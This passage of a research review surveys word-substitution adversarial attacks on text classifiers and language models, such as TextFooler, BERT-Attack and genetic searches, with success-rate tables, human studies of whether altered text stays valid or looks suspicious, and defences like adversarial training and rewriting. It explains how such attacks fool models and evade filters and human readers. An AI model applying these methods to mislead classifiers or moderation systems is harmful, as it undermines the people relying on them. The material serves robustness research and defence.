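| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
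| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

On the short film reviews, this is an attack success rate of about 87%. The older networks generally did worse. The accuracy of one of them, a recurrent network, fell from 89.8% to 0.3% on IMDB after the attack changed only 5.1% of the words.

The fake-news figure combines two very different results. The attack could easily make the models label a real article as fake, but making them label a fake article as real was much harder. Someone spreading false stories would need the second result, so the overall figure understates the difficulty of this kind of attack.

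To check whether the ranking of words mattered, Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead, changing the same share of them. BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews then fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The altered texts were fairly specific to the model under attack. The other two networks correctly classified 84% and 85% of the IMDB reviews that had misled BERT, but only 58% and 55% of the SNLI examples that had done so.

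### Other ways to alter the text

Other attacks keep most of this recipe and change one or two steps. DeepWordBug, from 2018, also ranks the words, but then misspells them by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. It limits the edit distance because a sentence encoder would be unreliable on misspelled text. TextAttack's guide notes a concern that a spellchecker could undo many of these changes. TextBugger, also from 2018, mixes misspellings with synonyms.

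A genetic attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018 takes substitutes from the same kind of word vectors as TextFooler, but it keeps a population of altered versions of the text. In each round, it changes one word in each version and then combines pairs of versions, favouring those that have lowered the model's confidence most. This takes many more queries, but it can find combinations of changes that TextFooler misses, because TextFooler never goes back to a word it has already replaced.

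BERT-Attack (2020) uses the language model BERT to suggest the substitutes. The program hides a word and has BERT predict what could fill the gap, as *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes. The suggestions usually fit the sentence grammatically but may not mean the same as the original word. Both "wonderful" and "dreadful" would fit into "The acting was ___", so the method depends heavily on its similarity filter.

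HotFlip, from 2017, is a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible swap would increase the model's error. It can therefore compare many swaps without running the model on each one.

### Comparing attacks by their components

Researchers originally wrote separate code for each attack and tested it on different texts and models, which made comparisons unreliable. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a library that rebuilds 16 published attacks, each from four interchangeable components. The goal function and the constraints are G and Cᵢ in the formal definition. The transformation generates possible changes, such as synonyms or misspellings. The search method determines which changes to try and in what order.

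| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearby words in a vector collection | Word and sentence similarity, part of speech | One word at a time, by importance |
| DeepWordBug | Letter edits | Edit distance | One word at a time, by importance |
| Genetic attack | Nearby words in a vector collection | Word similarity, share of words changed, fluency | Genetic algorithm |
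| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions for a hidden word | Sentence similarity, number of words changed | One word at a time, by importance |
| HotFlip | Swaps chosen by gradient | Word similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search |

All five attacks aim for any wrong label, and DeepWordBug can also aim for a particular one. The table shows why a higher success rate doesn't always mean a better search. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded on 95.8% of SNLI examples against one network, compared with 70.0% for the genetic attack. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) objects that the two attacks had different constraints. TextFooler filtered its texts with a sentence encoder, while the genetic attack used a language model to check fluency. The difference in success could therefore have come from looser constraints.

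Yoo and colleagues used the library to separate these effects by changing only the search method. They could not try every possibility, because a text with W words and T substitutes for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. A 20-word review with ten substitutes per word has about 7 × 10²⁰.

They attacked BERT and an older recurrent network on Yelp reviews and brief film reviews, and BERT alone on SNLI. They repeated each test in three search spaces, each a different combination of transformation and constraints. One took substitutes from word vectors, and the other two from WordNet and HowNet, databases that record how word meanings are related. They did not limit the number of queries. The table gives the success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews and, for the word-vector space, the average number of queries per successful attack.

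| Search method | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet | Queries (word vectors) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% | 61 |
| Words by importance, as in TextFooler | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% | 189 |
| Greedy search | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% | 810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% | 5,098 |
| Beam search, keeping eight versions | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% | 5,546 |
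| Particle swarm optimisation | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 20,279 |

Greedy search tries every substitution at every position, keeps only the best version, and then repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best versions (eight here). Particle swarm optimisation resembles the genetic algorithm, except that it also copies changes from the best versions found so far into each version.

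Across the 15 tests, particle swarm optimisation succeeded only 1.2 percentage points more often than beam search, and it typically needed about six times as many queries. The genetic algorithm beat beam search in one of the 15, although it used more queries in 11. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking words by importance for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm optimisation otherwise.

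The choice of search space affected success rates more than the choice of search method. TextFooler's search succeeded on 33.7% of Yelp reviews with word vectors and 91.9% with HowNet, while success rates across all search methods in the word-vector space ranged from 29.9% to 47.2%. Strict similarity cut-offs also had a large effect. With Yoo and colleagues' cut-off of 0.9, TextFooler's search with word vectors succeeded on only 17% of the short film reviews, compared with 87% in the original experiment, although the two groups attacked different copies of BERT and their filters were not identical.

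Yoo and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with the earlier finding that ranking the words is essential. In the WordNet search space, trying words in random order succeeded on 53.4% of short film reviews, and trying them in ranked order succeeded on 54.0%. The findings probably differ because the two experiments stopped at different points. Jin and colleagues limited the share of words that the random version could change, and changes to unimportant words counted towards the limit. Yoo and colleagues let the program continue until it had tried every word. Ranking may therefore help more by reducing the number of changes than by making an attack possible, though it also raised the success rate considerably on Yelp reviews with HowNet.

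### Reading a results table

A typical results table lists the target model, the dataset, either the accuracy before and after the attack or the attack success rate, the share of words changed, a similarity score and the average number of queries. Each successful attack shows that the model fails on a particular text, if the text's correct label is unchanged. To rank two attacks, readers also need to know that both used the same model, texts, constraints and query budget.

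A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a successful attack is of vulnerability, because a longer or better search might have succeeded. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, ran TextFooler against BERT on short film reviews with three query budgets. It succeeded on 13.7% of the reviews with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. If they had stopped at 50, BERT would have appeared to resist 86% of the attacks, but more than two-thirds of those failures became successes with another 100 queries.

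Decision-based attacks did better at the smallest budget, even though they had less information. LeapAttack, for example, succeeded on 90.7% of the reviews with 50 queries. These attacks first replace words at random until the label changes, then put back as many of the original words as they can. However, they altered the text more heavily. LeapAttack changed 23.6% of the words, while TextFooler changed 11.4%.

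A text that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) measured how small a change was enough to alter a model's answer on film reviews and tweets, using four models and four attacks, including TextFooler. The texts that were easiest or hardest to alter successfully were largely different for each attack. Raina and Gales also trained a program to predict which texts TextFooler could easily attack. Its predictions worked for a model it had not been trained on, but not for a different attack. They attribute this failure to the attacks' different rules about what counts as a small change.

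*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) argues that tests of larger models also support only limited conclusions when they use a fixed amount of computing power and a few model sizes, because changing the attacker's resources, the defender's resources or the model's size could greatly alter the attack's success rate.

### Organising tests around the model

Developers usually want to know what kinds of input their model handles badly, and they can learn little about this from a single attack's success rate. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing each model on eight kinds of change. Three affect characters: typing errors, look-alike characters and misspellings that sound the same. Three affect words: synonyms, other words that fit the context and altered inflections. Two affect whole sentences: rearranged syntax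 and added irrelevant text. The paper also labels each kind by whether it would come mainly from ordinary users, attackers or both.

The RobTest software makes at least 100 altered versions of each text at each level of change. It reports average performance, which is the share of altered versions that the model classifies correctly, and worst-case performance, which is the share of original texts for which the model classifies every altered version correctly. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, classified 95.3% of unaltered film reviews correctly. With typing errors at the lowest level, 0.05, it scored 90.1% on average but only 35.5% in the worst case.

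These scores came from changes made by fixed rules. When the program used confidence scores to choose which words to alter, average performance fell to 71.7%, as expected, but worst-case performance rose to 66.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this version tried fewer combinations because it altered only the words that seemed important. A worst-case score in such a report therefore reflects only the most damaging changes the program found.

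To get one score for each kind of change, they combine the results from the most heavily altered texts to the least. If θ₁, …, θₙ are the scores in that order and V₁ = θ₁, then

Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ for t = 2, …, n.

The paper sets β to 0.5, which gives half the total weight to the most lightly altered texts, on the grounds that these are the most likely to have kept their meaning. Under its formula, a smaller β puts less emphasis on heavily altered texts, although the paper states the opposite.

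The larger of two RoBERTa models did better on all eight kinds of change. A developer can use a profile like this to decide where to look for problems, such as unusual syntax or misspellings, though the profile depends on which attacks the software includes and how many versions it tries.

### Tests on large language models

Much of this work still targets small classifiers, for practical reasons. *Q-FAKER* (2025) argues that they cost less to run than large language models and can be just as accurate at tasks such as spam filtering. In its test on 1,000 examples, a BERT model trained for the task scored 98.4%, while two language models with about seven billion parameters each, given only instructions, scored 95.6% and 98.1%.

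Several recent studies have run older kinds of attack on newer models. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight decision-based word-substitution attacks with a limit of 100 queries per text. The paper's own attack searches for a small group of words that keeps the prediction stable when left unchanged, then replaces words from that group. The table shows its success rates against BERT, Google's Gemma 3 and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. "Zero-shot" means the model received instructions but no training for the task.

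| Dataset | BERT | Qwen2.5, trained for the task | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Gemma 3, zero-shot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yelp | 9.7% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| Yahoo | 39.7% | 46.2% | 93.5% | 88.7% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 47.5% | 32.1% | 44.1% | 62.2% |
| Amazon | 15.5% | 6.5% | 21.8% | 34.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 30.6% | 29.6% | 52.6% | 54.6% |

Word-substitution attacks still work on these models. The zero-shot models were generally easier to attack than BERT, so a newer or larger model is not automatically more robust than an older one. Training Qwen2.5 for the task reduced the attack success rate on all five datasets, and the trained version was harder to attack than BERT on four of them.

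Guo and colleagues also attacked three chat models with decision-based methods. On short film reviews, with 50 queries, the attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against Llama 2, 96.6% against Vicuna and 71.7% against a model they call GPT-4o, compared with 90.7% against BERT. On the longer Yelp reviews, with 200 queries, the attacks succeeded less often against Llama 2 (63.1%), Vicuna (74.7%) and the OpenAI model (50.7%), but more often against BERT (97.1%). It is unclear which OpenAI model they tested, because the version name they give belongs to a text-to-speech model.

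The success rates in these two papers are not comparable, even for the same attack. Against BERT on short film reviews, LeapAttack succeeded 37.6% of the time in Liang and colleagues' experiment and 90.7% of the time in Guo and colleagues', which allowed only half as many queries. It changed an average of 5.0% of the words in Liang and colleagues' experiment and 23.6% in Guo and colleagues'. The difference in how much the attack could change probably explains much of the gap in success rates.

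Other studies have tested somewhat larger models or different methods. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), language models write the altered texts instead of swapping words from a list. These texts misled GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on four classification tasks, and also misled models that were not used in the attack. *SEP-Attack* (2026) applied a transfer attack to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. All these models are older or much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, so the success rates may not carry over to those systems.

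Character-level tests of language models often use random errors without searching for harmful ones. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) gives GPT-2 and small Qwen2.5 models texts in which each character has a fixed chance of being replaced. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) adds typing errors at a set rate to exam questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) tests models compressed to save memory on text with character and word changes at two intensities. These tests measure how models cope with ordinary noise, but not how they would perform against someone who searches for the most damaging misspelling. The gap between RoBERTa's average and worst-case scores shows that the difference can be large.

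Ordinary misspellings still cause errors in language models. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025), summarising earlier work, reports that small mistakes such as "libarary" for "library" significantly reduce the performance of both small and large language models, though larger ones are somewhat more robust. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that models were not equally robust to typing errors modelled on those people make and to simpler artificial ones.

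## Studies with people as judges and writers of adversarial text

Most attack programs use automatic similarity scores to check whether an altered text is still valid. Several research groups have instead shown the altered texts to people, who often found that the meaning or the label had changed. Others have asked people to filter machine-generated examples or write new ones.

### Ratings of meaning and grammar

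Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler and the genetic attack met three of the four constraints in their definition, those on meaning, grammar and suspicion. For each attack and dataset, ten paid workers judged each of 100 successful examples. The workers saw the original and altered text side by side and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues required an average of 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

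TextFooler failed in one case when it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, and many readers would too.

A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some of these errors, such as "a grates, lanky flick", are very rare in human writing. In a test of whether altered text looks suspicious, workers judged whether film reviews were originals or TextFooler's versions. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

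Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to choose stricter cut-offs for TextFooler. Swapped words needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and whole texts at least 0.98, and the new text could not introduce errors that the grammar checker would catch. The average rating for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, depending on the dataset, but the attack rarely succeeded against BERT any more:

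| Dataset | Success with original constraints | Success with stricter constraints |
|---|---:|---:|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The cut-off for word similarity made the most difference. Without it, the success rate was between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised the rate by less than two percentage points. The low rates do not prove that BERT is robust, because they apply only to synonym swaps and such a strict cut-off probably also rejects some swaps that readers would accept.

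The same study tested whether TextFooler's higher reported success rate came from a better search or, as Yoo and colleagues suspected, from looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods TextFooler's original constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1%. With stricter constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's earlier lead had therefore come from its constraints. Its search did need far fewer queries per review, 77 compared with about 3,200 for the genetic search under the original constraints, and 27 compared with about 4,400 under the stricter ones.

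### A survey of nine attacks

Most attack papers with a human evaluation test only the attack they introduce and use very few judges. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks that change words. They recruited 178 people through universities, LinkedIn and similar channels, and the other 200 through a paid survey site. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words.

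Participants first saw one text at a time, without knowing which were altered. They labelled each one as positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

| Texts | Given the original label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA (faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% |
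| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm (PSO) | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But participants also disagreed with the stored label for 11% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

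For four of the attacks, including TextFooler, the share of correct labels was not significantly lower than for unaltered texts, but for BAE and CLARE it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. BAE and CLARE, like BERT-Attack, take their substitutes from a language model, and these substitutes can reverse the opinion in the text.

TextFooler's 85.9% is compatible with the poor ratings that Morris and colleagues collected because the two studies measured different things. A review can lose part of its meaning and still be clearly negative, so most of TextFooler's examples are valid if only the sentiment has to stay the same, but many are not if the meaning does too.

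When participants thought a text had been altered, they identified 45% of the changed words, and 52% in a separate task where they knew how many to look for. They also rated altered texts as less clear than unaltered ones, with scores of 2.60 and 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Texts with more changed words looked more suspicious but were no more likely to get the wrong label. Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced lightly and heavily altered texts, so the 60.3% figure might be lower in practice for an attack that usually changes only a few words.

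### When a text looks altered

Readers can be more or less suspicious of a text, since one odd letter may look like a typing mistake while several odd words suggest that a program changed it. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, asked paid workers to rate film reviews from 1 ("very confident" that a person wrote the text) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer altered it). They collected 3,715 ratings of original reviews and of versions produced by four attacks.

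The original reviews averaged 2.05 and the altered ones 2.42. Reviews altered by TextFooler (2.24) and the genetic attack (2.23) did not differ significantly from the originals. Those altered by BAE (2.68) and by an attack that uses misspellings (2.55) looked more suspicious.

The share of texts counted as suspicious depends on the rating cutoff. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count, workers suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. If every rating above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. Tonni and colleagues consider the lower cutoff closer to the 60.3% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. However, it also marks most of the original reviews as suspicious, and the gap between altered and original texts is ten percentage points with either cutoff, compared with 39 in the earlier survey.

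The difference is clearest for TextFooler, which all three studies tested:

| Study | Choices offered | Originals judged altered | TextFooler's texts judged altered |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Morris and colleagues | Real or altered | 18.6% | 57.0% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Human or altered | 21.4% | 61.5% |
| Tonni and colleagues | Scale of 1 to 5, counting 4 and 5 as altered | 17% | 21% |

The wider choice of answers may explain part of this, because unsure readers no longer had to choose a side. The balance of light and heavy changes in the second study may also have contributed. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants also found TextFooler more suspicious than BAE, while Tonni and colleagues' workers found the opposite. Tonni and colleagues could not explain the difference.

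Readers' expectations also affect their ratings. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told workers that most of the sentences were altered. The average rating for original reviews rose to 2.42, the same as for altered reviews in the main survey, although workers still found the originals the least suspicious.

Common measures of similarity to the original text barely correlated with how suspicious readers found the altered text. Tonni and colleagues therefore trained a program on the human ratings, and its predictions correlated moderately with people's judgements (0.515). They added it to TextFooler as a constraint and tested it on 23 reviews for which TextFooler's versions looked especially suspicious. Most workers judged the new version more human-looking in 18 of the 23 cases. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a program can learn to avoid some of the changes readers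 notice.

### Errors in the model that checks meaning

The model that an attack program uses to check meaning can also be wrong. Morris's *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives an example from textual entailment. The first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and an attack changes the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down".

The entailment model correctly changes its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". But the sentence encoder wrongly gives the two versions a high similarity score of 0.93, so the attack program accepts the change as harmless and records the entailment model's correct answer as an error.

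The program accepts an altered text if a similarity model scores its similarity to the original at or above a cut-off. If the altered text has the same meaning as the original and the attacked model gets it wrong, it is a first-order adversarial example. If the meaning has changed but the similarity score still meets the cut-off, it is a second-order adversarial example, whatever the attacked model outputs.

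Morris tested how easily the similarity model S can fail by replacing at least three words in a text with their opposites. This attack succeeded if the similarity score stayed above the cut-off. Morris compared it with an ordinary attack, which used synonyms to change the output of the target model F, and ran both at many cut-offs on nine combinations of model and dataset. At any cut-off, the ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often.

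Morris also compared two similarity measures, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, and BERTScore, which compares texts word by word. For each, Morris plotted the success of the ordinary attack against the success of the attack on S as the cut-off varied, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area is better because it means the measure lets through many first-order examples before it lets through many second-order ones. On a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1, the encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73, and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59. The encoder did better in all nine comparisons, though by only 0.001 in one of them.

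Morris takes the results to suggest that most published adversarial examples may be first-order. The evidence is weak because the two success rates come from different searches, and Morris did not ask people whether the synonym swaps had kept the meaning. The labels that Dyrmishi and colleagues collected are a more direct test, and the answer depends heavily on the attack. The same uncertainty arises when one chat model judges another's responses.

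### AdvGLUE: people as filters

Once people have removed the invalid examples, researchers can reuse the rest to compare models. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a test set for this purpose, AdvGLUE, from five tasks in GLUE, a widely used set of language tests. It combines filtered examples from automatic attacks with examples that people wrote or built from templates.

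Wang and colleagues made the automatic examples by attacking one model and keeping only the texts that also misled two others. For word-level attacks, they discarded texts with more than 15% of the words changed. Five workers then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the collection only if at least four chose the original text's label. The workers had qualified by labelling at least 85% of a set of ordinary examples correctly.

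Wang and colleagues state that around 90% of the automatic examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The appendix to *Adversarial GLUE* does not support this. It breaks down the losses for five word-level attacks, and most of the discarded texts never reached a human reader:

| Task | Did not mislead the other models | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Kept |
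|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

People rejected only 10% to 14% of all the examples, but they saw only about a fifth of them. They rejected between 53% and 71% of those they saw, depending on the task. A text that misleads one model but not another can still be valid, so the 90% figure measures how many examples failed Wang and colleagues' requirements, not how many were invalid.

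Even the 53% to 71% includes some ordinary human error. On unaltered text, the qualified workers' majority vote was correct for 95% of the sentiment examples and 85% of the MultiNLI examples. The rule that four out of five workers must agree is stricter than a majority vote, so some unaltered texts would have failed it too.

Models from 2021 did badly on the remaining examples. DeBERTa, the best model Wang and colleagues tested, averaged 60.9% on AdvGLUE, compared with 92.7% on the ordinary GLUE tests. BERT's average fell from 85.8% on GLUE to 33.7% on AdvGLUE. Examples written by people were generally the hardest.

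The highest score on the AdvGLUE leaderboard is 65.5%, from July 2022. There have been no entries since, so the leaderboard doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do. A high score from a newer model would be hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues published the test set with its annotations in January 2024 and the model may have seen the answers in training.

### Adversarial NLI: people as attackers

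People can also write adversarial text in place of an attack program. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), paid workers tried to mislead a model trained for natural language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment. Each worker received a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a sentence that deserved the label but that the model would get wrong. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt, and could make up to five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds.

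For example, one passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. A worker aiming for "contradiction" wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, and the model wrongly classified this as following from the passage. Because the worker writes a new sentence rather than altering an old one, there is no original meaning to preserve, and only the label needs checking. Two other people checked the label of each sentence that misled the model, and a third settled disagreements.

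After each round, Nie and colleagues trained new models with the collected examples and had workers attack those models. They switched from BERT to the stronger RoBERTa after the first round. In the third round, they added passages from news, fiction and other sources.

| Round | Models attacked | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average attempts per passage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
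| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, trained on more rounds | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The models became harder to mislead, though between the first two rounds this was due to a better model as well as the new training data. Human writers, like attack programs, produce many doubtful examples. Over all three rounds, the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors, so a success rate based on the writers' own labels would have been about twice as high.

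The final test sets contain only confirmed model errors, and an expert who reviewed 500 development examples from each round found 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable. In more than half of the examples, the right answer required facts or reasoning beyond the passage. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) extended this work by labelling the kinds of inference in all three development sets.

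Choosing examples that defeat a particular model biases the test against that model. The RoBERTa models that workers attacked in the third round scored 20.4% on that round's test, below the 33% expected from guessing. A BERT model trained on the first two rounds scored 33.4% on the same test, although BERT was weaker on ordinary entailment tests. The Adversarial NLI examples in AdvGLUE have the same bias, which may partly explain why they were so hard for the BERT and RoBERTa models tested there.

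After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on the first round's test, 48.9% on the second and 44.4% on the third. On the last two tests, a version given no passages scored within three percentage points of these results, so the passages added very little to RoBERTa's accuracy.

Researchers still use the dataset, but recent papers contain little evidence about how the best current systems perform on it. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) uses the third round as one of its tests of language models. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) describes existing scores on the dataset as high. *VAULT* (2025) reports accuracies of about 72% to 80% for a small RoBERTa model under different training methods. These are far above the 53.7% that a larger RoBERTa averaged in 2019, so the test conditions may have been different.

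*VAULT* also replaces the human writers and checkers with language models. One model writes the sentences, and three others must agree on the label before the example counts. This is cheaper than paying people, but it brings back the problem of second-order examples, since all the checkers could make the same mistake.

### Limits of human judgement

The wording of the question put to human judges can change a study's result. A ready-made form on Amazon's crowdwork site asks how "similar" two sentences are. Morris and colleagues warn that this wording favours attacks that replace words with synonyms, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning differs. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning.

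People disagree even when the question is clear. In Morris and colleagues' first set of ratings, only about five judges in ten chose the most common of the five answers. When Tonni and colleagues had three workers rate how suspicious each of 315 texts was, all three agreed on just 43. Three native English speakers recruited from their colleagues disagreed about as much on a smaller sample, so carelessness among paid workers is probably not the main cause. Averaging more ratings gives a steadier figure for an attack as a whole, but it cannot give a definite answer for a text that readers see differently.

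People are also too slow and expensive to guide an automatic search. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating of meaning, so ten ratings for each of 100 examples cost $60. But a search may consider 1,000 versions of a single review, and having ten people rate each version would cost $600. People can instead set the cut-offs beforehand or check a sample of the results, while a program makes the decisions during the search. Most of this evidence comes from short English reviews, which may be easier to judge than legal or news text.

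Ratings cannot show which constraints a real attacker faces. Dyrmishi and colleagues partly accept this, saying that the right criteria depend on the use and the threat model. A phishing email has to convince its reader, but an abusive comment that fails a test of meaning or naturalness may still serve its author's purpose.

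## Defence experiments and attempts to break the defences

Some defences for text classifiers change the model's training, and others act on each incoming text before the model classifies it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) found that most published work changes the training. A minority of methods have proofs of robustness. Researchers test the rest empirically, by attacking the defended model and counting how often it still gives the right answer.

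### Four kinds of defence

Adversarial training teaches the model with altered texts as well as ordinary ones. In its ideal form, developers look for the model parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training examples (x, y), of

max L(F_θ(x′), y).

Here x is a text, y is its correct label, L measures the model's error, and the maximum is taken over every altered version x′ that the rules allow. The model learns from the most damaging version of each text, but finding that version takes a lot of computation. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for a short film review, so attacking 10,000 reviews once would take about 1.7 million runs of the model. Even then, TextFooler often misses the worst version.

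Developers therefore take shortcuts. The most common is to attack an ordinary model once and add the altered texts to the training data. These texts cover only a tiny share of the possible changes, and they tailor the defence to the attack that produced them. Another shortcut is to change the vectors that represent the words inside the model, rather than the text itself, using gradients to push them in the direction that increases the error. This is much faster, but the shifted vectors may not correspond to any real words, so some methods keep each vector within the region spanned by a word and its synonyms.

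Detection uses a separate program to flag texts that look altered, which the system can then reject or handle differently. ADFAR, from 2021, replaces some of the words in flagged texts at random and leaves other texts alone. Detection harms innocent users when it mistakes their unusual writing for altered text. Human participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey also made this mistake, judging 21% of unaltered reviews to be computer-altered.

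A rewriting defence tries to undo the attacker's changes. A spellchecker can correct many misspellings, but it can't reverse synonym substitutions. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), Gupta, Blum and colleagues trained a language model called ATINTER to turn texts altered by TextFooler back into the originals. The training data also included the partly altered versions that TextFooler produces along the way, and unaltered texts that ATINTER had to leave unchanged. Developers can put the rewriter in front of a classifier without retraining it, but every prediction then requires running a second model. ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that only retrains the classifier.

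Randomising defences make many random variants of each text and combine the model's predictions for them. They rely on most variants losing the words the attacker chose. SAFER swaps words for random synonyms, and Sample Shielding deletes random parts of the text. Both must run the model many times, and the random changes can destroy the text's meaning. On textual entailment, Sample Shielding cut accuracy on unaltered text from 83.5% to 41.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

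The next table gives Gupta, Blum and colleagues' results for BERT under TextFooler, with no limit on queries. They report the share of attacks that failed, which is converted here into attack success rates (ASR).

| Defence | Film reviews (SST-2): accuracy before attack | Film reviews: ASR | News topics: accuracy before attack | News topics: ASR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 92.4% | 95.2% | 94.9% | 81.8% |
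| Adversarial training | 88.4% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 80.9% |
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 84.3% |
| Sample Shielding (random deletion) | 76.8% | 93.4% | 90.8% | 47.4% |
| ADFAR (detection, then random changes) | 89.9% | 80.5% | 92.4% | 41.7% |
| ATINTER (rewriting) | 92.0% | 76.0% | 94.7% | 27.0% |

ATINTER did best, but it had been trained on TextFooler's own changes. Against BAE, which takes its substitutes from a language model, it barely lowered the ASR on film reviews, from 66.1% to 65.8%. It did reduce the success rate of DeepWordBug's misspellings from 81.4% to 74.7%, although it had never been trained on them. Larger rewriters worked better. Averaged over five attacks, the ASR on film reviews was 78% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter and 54% with a three-billion-parameter one.

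Gupta, Blum and colleagues did not design an attack on the rewriter itself. They expect such an attack to be difficult because the attacker never sees the rewriter's scores, but they advise anyone who wants to use the rewriter to check this.

### A comparison under shared conditions

Papers on text defences have often used different attacks with different limits, so their results are hard to compare. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven defences for BERT under the same rules. Each altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original. The attacker could consider up to 50 substitutes per word and could change up to 30% of the words in a news text or 10% in a full-length film review. Total queries were limited to 50 times the number of words in the text, or about 2,200 for a typical news text.

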